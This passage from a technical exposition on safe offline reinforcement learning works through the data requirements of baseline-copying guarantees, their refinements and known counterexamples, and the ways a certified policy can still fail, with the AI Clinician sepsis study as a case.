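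Rare pairs do not appear in the formula. The proof treats whatever the baseline does between two well-recorded decisions as part of one long action. The batch shows where these long actions lead because the baseline carried them out, so the theorem requires the baseline to have produced the batch.

The copying theorem improves on the guarantee for ordinary batch learning because it needs data only on the state-action pairs where the learner changes the policy. The ordinary guarantee requires enough records of every pair, so a single missing pair makes it useless.

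### What a threshold of 20 guarantees

For a problem the size of the grid, with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, returns up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the formula is about 25.6. For a margin of 0.1, the condition for ordinary learning given earlier requires about 8.2 million records of every state-action pair. The copying theorem requires four times as many, 32.8 million, for its first term to fall to 0.1, but only for the pairs the method changes. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a tighter proof could halve the first term, which would remove the factor of four.

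At m = 20, a value they used in the experiments, the first term is

80 · √( 0.1 × 25.6 ) ≈ 128.

Returns in the grid never exceed 1, and the baseline's value is 0.4, so no policy can be worse than the baseline by more than 0.4. The model can't predict an improvement above 1, so ζ is at least 127. Reducing the first term alone to 1 takes 328,000 records of each changed pair. The largest batches in the test had 10,000 trajectories, or perhaps a few hundred thousand steps across all 100 pairs.

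The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety in the grid at thresholds of this size, and the safety observed there is an experimental result. Laroche and colleagues also say the theorem predicts the small losses they saw with very good baselines in random environments. But with 50 states and a threshold of 10, the first term is about 236, so the theorem is consistent with a loss of any size.

A simpler calculation suggests why 20 records were enough in practice. Ordinary learning went wrong when one slip made "down" look like a reliable way to go right. With 20 records of "down", about 15 would have to be slips to the right for it to look as good as "right". Each record has a 10% chance of being such a slip, so the chance of this happening is about one in 100 billion. Smaller errors remain common, since a success rate of 75% estimated from 20 records has a standard error of about 10 percentage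 points, but they usually lead to a slightly worse choice rather than a catastrophe. The theorem, by contrast, has to allow for the largest plausible error in every pair, always in the harmful direction.

### Tighter thresholds

Much of the data the theorem requires is due to the factor 2^S, which allows for an action that could lead to any set of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by rewriting the environment so that each random outcome becomes a series of yes-or-no outcomes. For example, if an action can lead to five squares, the agent either goes to the first square or does not. If it does not, it either goes to the second or does not, and so on. These intermediate steps carry no reward and no discount, so every policy keeps its value.

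Each random step now has only two possible outcomes, which makes their probabilities easier to estimate. The rewritten environment has more states, up to S²A, but the formula depends only on the logarithm of this number. The rewriting happens only in the proof, so the analyst can run the same algorithm on the same batch and state a smaller ζ.

Wienhöft and colleagues offer two versions, one that keeps the original inequality for estimated probabilities and one that replaces it with a tighter calculation based on the beta distribution. The table applies the formulas for both, with four actions and the same γ, δ and range of returns as before.

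| Bound | First term at m = 20, 25 states | Records per changed pair for a first term of 0.1, 25 states | The same, 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | 128 | 32.8 million | 903 million |
| Two outcomes, original inequality | 96 | 18.3 million | 27.7 million |
| Two outcomes, beta distribution | 63 | 13.3 million | 22.5 million |

The requirement now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it, which is a large improvement for big problems. For the small grid, the best of these bounds still allows a loss of about 63 at the threshold that worked.

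### A budget for changes

The threshold treats an action with 19 records very differently from one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks as 1/√N(s, a), and the analyst chooses ε. Changing the probability of a poorly recorded action uses up more of the budget.

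In the four-action example, let e be 1/√N and let the budget ε be 0.1. Moving a probability of 0.1 from action 2 to action 3 uses 0.038 of the budget, and moving it from action 1 to action 4 uses 0.060. The policy with the highest estimated value within the budget drops action 1, takes action 2 slightly less often, and raises the probability of action 4 from 0.2 to about 0.39. If action 4 is actually worth 0, this policy falls short of the baseline by 0.29, while ordinary learning falls short by 1.8. The soft version thus takes some risk on rare actions that look promising, but the budget limits that risk.

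The first of Nadjahi and colleagues' two safety theorems limits the loss to ε·V_max/(1 − γ), provided that the new policy's choices in every state have at least as high a value under the estimated model as the baseline's, when the baseline is followed afterwards. The soft algorithm meets this condition if it stops after one round of improvement. In the grid, a margin of 0.1 allows an ε of at most 0.005. By the paper's error estimate, moving a tenth of the probability from one action to another requires about 26,500 records of each action, and moving all of it requires about 2.7 million.

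The second theorem covers the full algorithm, which runs for many rounds. It assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly along a trajectory. More precisely, the average error estimate at the next step must be at most κ times the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

Scholl and colleagues found that this assumption fails in a simple environment. The starting state has one action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Each visit to the start produces one visit to an end state, so an end state has on average 1/n as many records as the start. Since the error estimate shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of records, the average error at the next step is at least √n times the error at the start. The assumption fails whenever √n is above 1/γ, which requires only two end states at γ = 0.95.

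The counterexample refutes the claim that the soft version is provably safe in general. Its environment has only one action, and therefore only one policy, so it does not show the algorithm returning a bad policy. But environments where an action can lead to several states are common, so an analyst can't dismiss the failure as a rare exception.

Scholl and colleagues then repaired the method by requiring every returned policy to meet the first theorem's condition, and they proved the repaired version safe. They report that the bounds of the provably safe algorithms become useful only with huge amounts of data. In their tests on two benchmarks, another variant, which has no safety proof, performed best in the family. An analyst who picks that variant therefore gives up the theorem's guarantee, though at realistic batch sizes that guarantee would have been weak.

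### When the baseline's probabilities are unknown

Doctors do not record how likely they were to choose each treatment. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate such probabilities from the batch. For each state, they divide the number of times the baseline took an action by the number of visits to that state. If a state never appears in the batch, they give all actions equal probability there.

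Their theorem adds a second term to the permitted loss:

(2·R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3·S·A + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, n is the number of trajectories, and the total error probability rises to δ + 2δ′. In the grid with δ′ = 0.05, this term is about 5 for 10,000 trajectories, and it takes about 25 million to reduce it to 0.1. Raising m does not help, because the term measures how well the batch identifies the baseline. If a setting could remove it, an analyst could take an empty batch, claim that an excellent policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy.

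The proof also applies the original theorem as if the estimated baseline had produced the batch. Simão and colleagues justify this by noting that the batch is more likely under the estimate than under the true baseline. This argument is informal, because the original theorem concerns a policy fixed before the data are collected.

They tested the method on the simulated helicopter, with 1,000 batches of each size. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average. The table shows each method's mean score and how often its policy scored above the baseline's average. The estimated baselines here come from a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions.

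| Method | Above baseline, 3,000 steps | Mean, 3,000 steps | Above baseline, 10,000 steps | Mean, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict copying, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| Strict copying, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft version, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Penalty method | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
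| Ordinary deep learning | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

With 10,000 steps, all four copying methods beat the baseline in at least 95% of runs, the rate that a user with δ = 0.05 would want. With 3,000 steps, only the soft version with the true baseline did. Copying an estimated baseline was still much safer than either alternative, but 42% of the strict version's policies did worse than the true baseline. The researchers used earlier results in the same simulator to set the thresholds, which were only 3 for the larger batches and 1 for the smaller ones. These thresholds applied to sums that count nearby states as partial records.

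In random environments with 50 states, strict copying did slightly better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one. But in the worst 1% of runs on small batches, the policies it produced with the estimated baseline performed about as badly as that baseline, which performed well below the true one.

### Sharing records between actions

Engelen and colleagues reduce the need for data by using knowledge about the environment. In a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in many squares. If the analyst knows which state-action pairs have the same probabilities, even without knowing their values, the learner can pool the records for those pairs. Fifty pairs with four records each would together have 200, enough to meet a threshold of 200 that no pair would reach alone.

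A second technique removes actions before looking at any data. For each action, it computes the result if every random outcome were as favourable as possible. If that result is worse than what the agent could secure with another action under the least favourable outcomes, no optimal policy takes the action, and the learner can ignore it. The researchers also tried a more exact test using automated theorem-proving software, but it was too slow to be practical. One program took six hours to determine that it could not remove a single state-action pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

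They compared these methods with ordinary baseline copying in five environments, using 1,024 random seeds for each and a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to 100 in two other environments and had no effect in the remaining three.

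In the worst runs, however, some policies in three environments were worse than the baseline, and pooling made these losses larger because one wrong estimate affected many pairs at once. This qualifies the paper's statement that pooling is guaranteed to perform at least as well as ordinary copying. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the losses and kept the savings in data.

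Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss stayed within the permitted ζ, but at δ = 0.05, ζ was about 2,895 in a taxi simulation and 41 in rock-paper-scissors. If each round is worth one point either way, the scores for winning and losing all 20 rounds differ by only 40. At the higher threshold, ζ was still 19.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Baseline copying assumes that the baseline is acceptable where data are scarce. Galesloot and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a shield, the restriction on risky actions mentioned earlier. The analyst must list the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions, but need not give their probabilities.

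The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each transition probability, so that the intervals are all correct at once with probability at least 0.9. For each action, it then finds the chance of reaching a target before an unsafe state if the probabilities are as unfavourable as the intervals allow and the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action if the remaining risk exceeds a limit, which was 20% in three of the four test problems and 1% in the Pacman maze. The method divides the baseline's probability on blocked actions equally among the allowed ones, and the learner copies this corrected baseline on rare state-action pairs.

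The improvement reported earlier, including worst runs in Pacman that beat the unshielded average, came with thresholds between 3 and 7. At such counts the intervals are almost uninformative. In the 64-state Frozen Lake, if each move has three possible outcomes, it takes about 120 records to narrow an interval to 0.2 on either side of the estimate. Much of the protection on small batches must therefore come from the analyst's map of possible transitions. When no action passes in a state, the method allows the one closest to the limit and any others nearly as good, and the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

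The guarantee also applies to single actions rather than whole trajectories. It ensures that after an allowed action, the agent could still keep its risk within the limit, ignoring risks it has already taken. Suppose an action has a 19% chance of disaster and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where a safe action is also available. A shield with a 20% limit allows the risky action every time, but a policy that takes it ten times before moving on has an 88% chance of disaster.

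Correcting the baseline also has a drawback for the other guarantee. Any guaranteed improvement is over the corrected baseline, but the original theorem assumes that the baseline is the policy that produced the batch.

### What copying costs

Where data are scarce, a learner that copies the baseline also copies its mistakes. Suppose doctors give a harmful drug to one patient in 500, and a batch of 5,000 patients contains ten such cases. Even if all ten patients died, strict copying with a threshold of 20 cases would keep giving the drug at the same rate. The relaxed version would stop giving it, which is the best argument for using that version even though it has no supporting theorem.

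The strict version cannot improve on a very consistent baseline, because it can change its behaviour in a state only by moving probability between actions that are well recorded there, and it needs at least two. If a hospital has a million records of its standard drug and none of the alternative, the method returns the hospital's current policy, however poor the standard drug is. This restriction does the most harm when the baseline is bad, as in the random environments where ordinary learning beat baseline copying on small batches.

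The loss may be temporary if the hospital deploys the new policy and records more data. Under strict copying, doctors keep using each rare treatment at the old rate, so its records accumulate and eventually pass the threshold. The relaxed version may stop using a treatment after a few unlucky cases, and then no new records would show that it was good. Laroche and colleagues found that the relaxed version does better, but for this reason they mention learning from successive batches as a possible exception.

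## How a certified policy can still be bad

### Bad policies among those returned

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collect a small batch and run the same safe algorithm at δ = 0.05. It returns a bad policy to 40 of them, a good policy to 10, and "No Solution Found" to the other 950. The guarantee holds because only 4% of the batches led to a bad policy, but 40 of the 50 hospitals that changed their policy, or 80%, made things worse.

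A certified policy can still be bad because a refusal counts as meeting the safety constraint, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states.

Most of the policies that pass the test can be bad when most candidates are bad and the batches are too small to tell good from bad. Suppose the search finds a bad candidate at 800 hospitals and one slightly better than the baseline at 200, and each candidate has a 5% chance of passing. Then, on average, 40 bad policies and 10 good ones pass. If larger batches let the good candidates pass 90% of the time, 180 good policies and at most 40 bad ones pass, so at most about 18% of the policies that pass are bad. This share therefore depends on how often the search finds good candidates and how often they pass, neither of which is controlled by δ.

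As noted earlier, the safety criterion also ignores the size of a failure. Some bounds do more than it requires, though. With Hoeffding's inequality and a margin m, a fixed policy that is worse than the required level by g can pass only if its estimate is too high by m + g. The probability of that is at most

δ^((1 + g/m)²).

At δ = 0.05, a policy with a shortfall equal to the margin is certified on at most one batch in 160,000. A policy with a shortfall of a tenth of the margin can be certified on 2.7% of batches. Large failures are therefore very unlikely when the margin is narrow, but a wide margin gives little protection beyond the 5% limit that δ already sets.

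Another option is to limit the average loss instead of the failure rate. If 4% of batches lead to a loss of 0.6 and the rest to none, the average loss is 0.024. If those 4% lead to a loss of only 0.01, the average is 0.0004. Both cases meet the safety criterion at δ = 0.05, but a limit of 0.01 on the average loss would rule out the first. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) controls expected risk in this way, whereas the methods described so far give high-probability bounds. It can also make an unsafe model usable by rejecting some of its proposed actions. However, a limit on the average may still allow large losses more often than some users can accept.

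### A good average with rare disasters

The guarantee covers only the mean return. Suppose the baseline policy has a return of 0.60 on every run, while a candidate has a return of 0.65 on 99% of runs and 0 on the rest. The candidate's mean return is 0.6435, so it counts as an improvement, even if a return of 0 means that a patient died.

A small batch may contain no disasters. Even if the candidate itself produced the data, 200 runs would include none with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The candidate can also pass when the batch does contain disasters. A typical set of 1,000 runs would include about ten, and Hoeffding's lower bound would still be about 0.605, above the baseline's 0.60.

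An analyst who cares about such runs can bound the variance of returns as well as their mean. The variance of the weighted returns is the wrong quantity for this. In the earlier website example, the rewards from action A have a variance of 0.24, but the weighted rewards have a variance of 11.6. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, show that reweighting corrects the mean but not the variance. Their estimator is

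average of wR² − (average of wR in one half of the batch) × (average of wR in the other half).

Using separate halves avoids the bias that would come from squaring any trajectory's weight. The estimator yields exact confidence intervals, as well as tighter bootstrap intervals that are only approximate. However, its own variance grows exponentially with trajectory length, so long trajectories require enormous batches. Variance also treats unusually high returns like unusually low ones, so a policy that returns 0.35 on 99% of runs and 1 on the rest has the same variance as the candidate with the rare disasters.

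A more direct approach is to limit the probability of a disaster. The analyst defines a second reward that is 1 if the run avoids disaster and 0 otherwise, then applies any of the earlier lower bounds to it. This is equivalent to bounding a low quantile, the return that a given share of runs fall below. That share has to be smaller than the disaster rate of concern. Only 1% of the candidate's runs end in disaster, so its 5% quantile misses them and, at 0.65, looks better than the baseline's 0.60.

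Rare events take a lot of data to rule out. To show at δ = 0.05 that a policy's disaster rate is at most 1%, an analyst needs 299 runs of that policy without a disaster. If one run ends in disaster, the analyst needs 473 runs in total. For a limit of 0.1%, the analyst needs about 3,000 runs without a disaster. If the policy always takes an action that appears in only 5% of the records, the disaster-free figures grow twentyfold, to about 6,000 records for the 1% limit and 60,000 for the 0.1% limit.

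### Predicting a single run

A patient may want to know the outcome of the next run rather than the average outcome. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) shows how to compute an interval that contains the return of a new run under the candidate policy with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Foffano and colleagues first train a model on part of the batch to predict a range of returns from the starting state. For each remaining trajectory, they measure how far the actual return lies outside the predicted range. They weight each error by how much more likely the candidate policy is than the behaviour policy to produce that return from that starting state. They then widen the predicted range until it covers 95% of the total weight, reserving some weight for the new run. Earlier versions used the same adjustment at both ends, which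 kept the interval centred on the behaviour policy's typical return. Foffano and colleagues adjust each end separately, and their intervals were shorter in a simulated inventory problem.

The 95% is a probability over both the batch and the new run, so an unlucky batch can give an interval that contains far fewer than 95% of future returns. The interval may also exclude rare, disastrous returns. For the candidate above, an interval containing only 0.65 contains the return on 99% of runs. A 99.5% interval would have to include 0, but it requires at least 199 trajectories, even when the candidate itself produced them. With fewer, the reserved weight alone exceeds 0.5%, and the interval covers every possible return.

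### Dependent records

These bounds are valid only if their assumptions about the data are true, including the assumption that trajectories are independent. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 trajectories, one per visit, from 100 patients with 100 visits each, and each patient's result is the same at every visit. The batch then contains only as much information about the average patient as 100 independent trajectories. At δ = 0.05, an analyst who counts visits would use a Hoeffding margin of 0.012 instead of the correct 0.122. Averaging each patient's weighted returns and treating the patient as one record corrects this error.

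The records are also dependent if the hospital changed its policy after seeing earlier results. Betting bounds can still be valid in this case, because each bet requires only the correct probabilities for the next record given all earlier records. The hospital can therefore change its policy between records as long as it logs the probabilities it used for each one.

Analysts can introduce dependence themselves by using self-normalised weights. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) point out in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that dividing by the total weight makes every term depend on all the others. ("Seldonian" algorithms are those with the kind of guarantee discussed here.) Many standard inequalities, including Hoeffding's, do not apply to these terms, so analysts who use such weights need a bound designed for them, like the one by Kuzborskij and colleagues.

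Reusing test data, discussed earlier, is a related mistake, because a revised candidate then depends on the trajectories used to judge it.

### Wrong behaviour probabilities

The weights are correct only if the analyst knows how likely the behaviour policy was to take each recorded action. Suppose a website took action A 5% of the time, but the analyst believes it was 4%. Each record with A then gets a weight of 25 instead of 20, and the estimated value of always taking A rises from 0.60 to 0.75. More records narrow the margin but don't correct the estimate. In sequential problems the errors multiply, so if every ratio is 5% too high, the weight of a 20-step trajectory is 2.65 times its correct value.

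Organisations whose decisions come from a program can log the probability of each decision. Others have to estimate these probabilities. For single decisions, Sawarni and colleagues warn that putting estimated probabilities into the weights gives worse policies unless the estimation errors shrink about as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of logged decisions. This is too much to expect from many machine-learning methods. They instead use a doubly robust correction, which makes the remaining error depend on the product of the errors in the estimated probabilities and the predicted outcomes. If both errors are about 0.1, the product is about 0.01. To use the resulting guarantee, the analyst must know an upper limit on this product.

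Foffano and colleagues prove that errors in the estimated weights can also lower the coverage of intervals for single runs, by half the average absolute error. If that average is 0.1, an interval meant to contain 95% of runs may contain only 90%.

### Hidden causes of actions and outcomes

Even a perfect estimate of how often doctors chose a treatment is not enough if they chose it using information missing from the records, a problem called unobserved confounding. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are fit and half are frail, and doctors can tell which but do not record it. A drug lowers every patient's chance of recovery by ten percentage points.

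| Patients | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Frail | 20% | 40% | 50% |

In the records, 72% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 58% of the others, because most of those who took it were fit. Half of all patients took the drug, so every record with the drug gets a weight of 2. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's lower bound on the value of giving the drug to everybody is about 0.70. Current practice has a value of 0.65, so the new policy is certified as better, although its true value is 0.60 and the best policy would give the drug to nobody.

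*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, which observational data suggested reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In a randomised trial, researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because it dangerously increased heart disease, and prescriptions later fell by 80%. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well.

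No method can recover the true value if hidden causes may have any strength. Kallus and Zhou therefore have the analyst set a limit Γ on how much hidden information can multiply or divide the odds of a treatment. If the recorded information gives a patient's treatment a probability of 1/w, the correct weight lies between

1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1).

When Γ = 1, there is no hidden cause and both limits equal w. The method searches for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline across all weights between these limits. It compares both policies under the same weights, for the same reason as the robust method by Petrik and colleagues does.

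Suppose the baseline in the drug example is to treat nobody. At Γ = 1.2, giving everybody the drug still appears better by at least 0.058. The guaranteed advantage disappears at about Γ = 1.37, and the method then ranks the baseline above treating everyone. The doctors' hidden knowledge corresponds to a Γ of about 2.3, so an analyst who judged 1.2 to be enough would choose the harmful policy.

Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is large enough, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n. More data does not reduce the uncertainty due to hidden causes.

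The policies were learned from 48,458 records of the hormone study and evaluated on data from 13,594 women in the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, whose size was varied. With moderate bonuses, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method avoided harm and, for some values of Γ, found an improvement. With large bonuses, treating most women was the right choice, and the robust method missed some of the benefit by treating too few.

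One suggested way to choose Γ is to remove each recorded variable in turn and measure how much this changes the estimated odds of treatment. In the hormone data, most variables other than age changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If no hidden cause is likely to matter more than those variables, a policy should be safe for Γ up to 1.2. This makes the judgement easier to discuss, but the records don't show that a hidden cause resembles the recorded variables.

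Later work has tightened the bounds. Kallus and Zhou require the correct weights to average out only over the whole population, but this must also hold within every group of patients with the same recorded characteristics. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes their bounds as looser than necessary and derives sharp ones. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) combines sharp bounds with doubly robust estimation, but still calls choosing Γ, the limit on confounding, an unresolved issue. Tighter bounds let a method find more improvements at a given Γ, but they don't make a wrong Γ any safer.

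Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that a little confounding at every decision can bias estimates by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

One method gets useful bounds by assuming that hidden causes affect only one decision. In treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the first dose of antibiotics and also affect the patient's survival, but later decisions mostly follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis care and of treatment for autistic children, the method showed how strong the confounding would have to be to change which policy looked best. A simpler bound became nearly useless even when confounding was negligible. Whether the method suits a particular hospital depends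 on whether its staff follow the protocols after the first decision.

Hidden causes can remain even when software makes the decisions. Namkoong and colleagues note that automated systems at technology firms often use information that the firms don't log. Randomising the decisions, or recording every input to them, removes the problem for data collected afterwards.

### A changing environment

Thomas and colleagues say their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes. Suppose a candidate's value fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.50 while a company collected its data, and the baseline's value stayed at 0.55. The candidate's average over the batch is 0.60, so with enough data it passes, even though it is already worse than the baseline.

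Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, test a forecast of the candidate policy's future value. They reweight each past trajectory to estimate how the candidate would have done at that time, then fit a curve to the estimates and extend it into the future, whereas standard methods are equivalent to fitting a flat line. They compute confidence bounds with a version of the bootstrap and replace the baseline only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound.

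Forecasting takes more data than averaging. With a straight-line trend and equally noisy estimates, the variance of the fitted value at the end of the batch is four times that of the overall average, so the same precision takes four times as many trajectories. Predicting half a batch-length past the end takes 13 times as many as the average does, and importance weights add to the noise.

The method also replaces one assumption with another, since the future is predictable only if changes follow a pattern. Chandak and colleagues prove that it is not enough to assume the environment's transition probabilities change slowly. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, a total change of 0.001 in each action's transition probabilities can change a policy's value by 0.38 between one trajectory and the next. The largest possible total reward is 20, so 50 such changes could take a policy's value from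 zero to almost the maximum.

They therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve that their formula can represent. This is plausible for a robot whose battery slowly wears out, but not for one that suddenly breaks a leg. They also assume that past actions do not cause the change. A hospital violates this condition if its own use of an antibiotic makes bacteria resistant, even if resistance develops gradually.

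For single decisions, Sawarni and colleagues show that abstention can hedge against small differences between the recorded population and the one the policy will serve. Abstaining involves no prediction of how the population will change, so it is better suited to small differences than to a continuing trend.

### Rewards that leave something out

A bound on clicks guarantees nothing about sales or complaints. An advertising policy could pass the test by showing misleading advertisements that people regret clicking on. In diabetes care, a reward based on average blood sugar could favour a policy that occasionally lets levels fall dangerously low.

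The remedy is to give each important outcome its own reward and test. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a simulated diabetes system from 2019 that avoids policies leading to dangerously low blood sugar. The analyst has to divide δ among the tests, which widens the bounds, and each extra requirement adds another test that a candidate policy can fail.

A test can cover only outcomes that somebody thought of and recorded. If a treatment damages the kidneys years later and the records end after a month, no test on those records can detect the damage. Ozisik and Thomas similarly say that the mathematical guarantees in their diabetes example cannot replace medical oversight.

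### Corrupted records

A few false entries can also invalidate a bound. Each trajectory influences the weighted average in proportion to its weight, so a mistake in a heavily weighted record shifts the average far more than one in a typical record. In mountain car, a single false record with the largest possible weighted return, about 1.5 billion, would raise the average of 100,000 trajectories by about 15,000.

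Ozisik and Thomas measured how many false trajectories it takes, in the worst case, for a bad policy to pass the safety test. They used a small gridworld and a diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In each, they chose a candidate about 0.07 worse than the baseline and started with 1,500 genuine trajectories. With ordinary importance weights and Hoeffding's inequality, 49 false trajectories (3.2% of the resulting batch) were enough for the candidate to pass, and with self-normalised weights, one was enough.

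They caution that this does not make ordinary weights more robust in general. The self-normalised estimate was more accurate to begin with, so a small error was enough to push its bound above the baseline's value, whereas the ordinary bound started much lower.

The experiments assumed the most damaging possible errors, and random mistakes would usually do less harm. But false records can appear without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas give the example of software misreading hand-written notes, and point out that a wrongly configured insulin pump might produce 49 trajectories in one morning. Practitioners often cannot remove such records by filtering out unusual ones, because genuine rare events can look just as unusual.

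Their defence, called Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user specifies k, the most false trajectories the batch might contain, and α, the most they may raise the lower bound. With ordinary weights, the cap is roughly αn/k, where n is the number of genuine trajectories. In the diabetes simulation with self-normalised weights and α = 0.01, it took 65 false trajectories for the bad policy to pass, compared with 1 without Panacea. With ordinary weights and α = 0.1, the bad policy did not pass in either problem in any test, with up to about 150 false trajectories.

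The protection works only if k is large enough, and the user has to estimate k, for example from the known error rate of the software that processes the records. A cautious estimate can make the test useless. With 1,500 trajectories and α = 0.1, allowing for one false record gives a cap of about 150, which would not affect the website example, where the largest weight is 20. Allowing for 49 false records gives a cap of about 3, which would lower the average weighted return in that example from 0.60 to about 0.09.

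## Hospital records and language models

Intensive care records have many of these problems. Each patient's treatment involves a long series of decisions, doctors act on signs they do not write down, and some treatments are rare for some kinds of patient. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used a lower confidence bound on such records to choose a treatment policy. The policy, called the AI Clinician, sets the doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

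### Choosing one sepsis policy out of 500

The training data came from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. Each trajectory covers up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis in four-hour steps, so it has at most 18 decisions. Each of the two treatments has five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions. A clustering algorithm used 48 variables to assign the patient's condition at each step to one of 750 states. The only reward, given at the end, is 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

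Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another, discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy in the resulting model. They did this 500 times with different random selections of 80% of the admissions. For each policy, they used the remaining 20% to compute a self-normalised estimate of its value and a 95% bootstrap lower bound. They kept the policy with the highest lower bound, which was above the upper bound for the doctors' policy.

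The policy with the highest of 500 bounds is likely to be one whose value was overestimated, an effect called the winner's curse. With 500 equally good policies and independent errors, the highest estimate would on average be about 3 standard errors too high, which is more than a 95% bound subtracts. The effect was probably smaller here, because all 500 estimates came from the same hospital's patients and their errors were related. The researchers also tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 units elsewhere in the United States. This test avoids the winner's curse because those patients' data weren't used to choose the policy. The median bootstrap estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

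A rough calculation suggests that 84.5 is implausibly high. The second database recorded only deaths in hospital, and 16.4% of its patients died there. With the paper's discount of 0.99 per step and trajectories of about 14 steps, that death rate gives a value of about 58, close to the doctors' 56.9. A value of 84.5 implies a death rate of about 1.4%, or about 8% without the discount. The policy would have to prevent at least half the deaths by adjusting two treatments. According to the same paper, attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

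The result also depended on how the researchers grouped the patients. In one check, they kept the policy fixed and used 500 different groupings to estimate the doctors' probabilities of choosing each action. The policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4% of the groupings.

### How few patients count

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined policies learned from the same Boston database in much the same way. It appeared a few months before the AI Clinician paper, and Komorowski and two others worked on both.

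They learned policies from 80% of the patients and evaluated them on the other 3,855. If a policy recommends a single action at each step, a patient's trajectory counts only if the doctors followed every recommendation. On average, 25 patients met this condition. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because doctors have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

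Even if all 25 patients had survived, Hoeffding's lower bound on the survival rate would be 0.755, below the 0.79 that the doctors achieved. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would give a bound of 0.89, but that bound would be valid only if the 25 were a random sample of patients treated as the policy advises, and short stays are heavily overrepresented among them.

The AI Clinician's evaluation used a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and takes some other action 1% of the time. This gives every patient a nonzero weight, but the few patients whose treatment always matched the recommendations still dominate the estimate. Suppose doctors take the recommended action 20% of the time and a particular alternative 10% of the time. The recommended action multiplies a trajectory's weight by 4.95. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions,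 the alternative multiplies the weight by 0.0042. A single disagreement therefore makes the weight about 1,200 times smaller.

The learned policies were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and reran the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

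### Bad policies that score well

In the same study, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform every other policy under one self-normalised estimator. The only trajectories that match this policy come from patients who received neither treatment, and doctors withhold these treatments mainly from lower-risk patients. The estimator then uses these patients' survival rate as its estimate for all patients.

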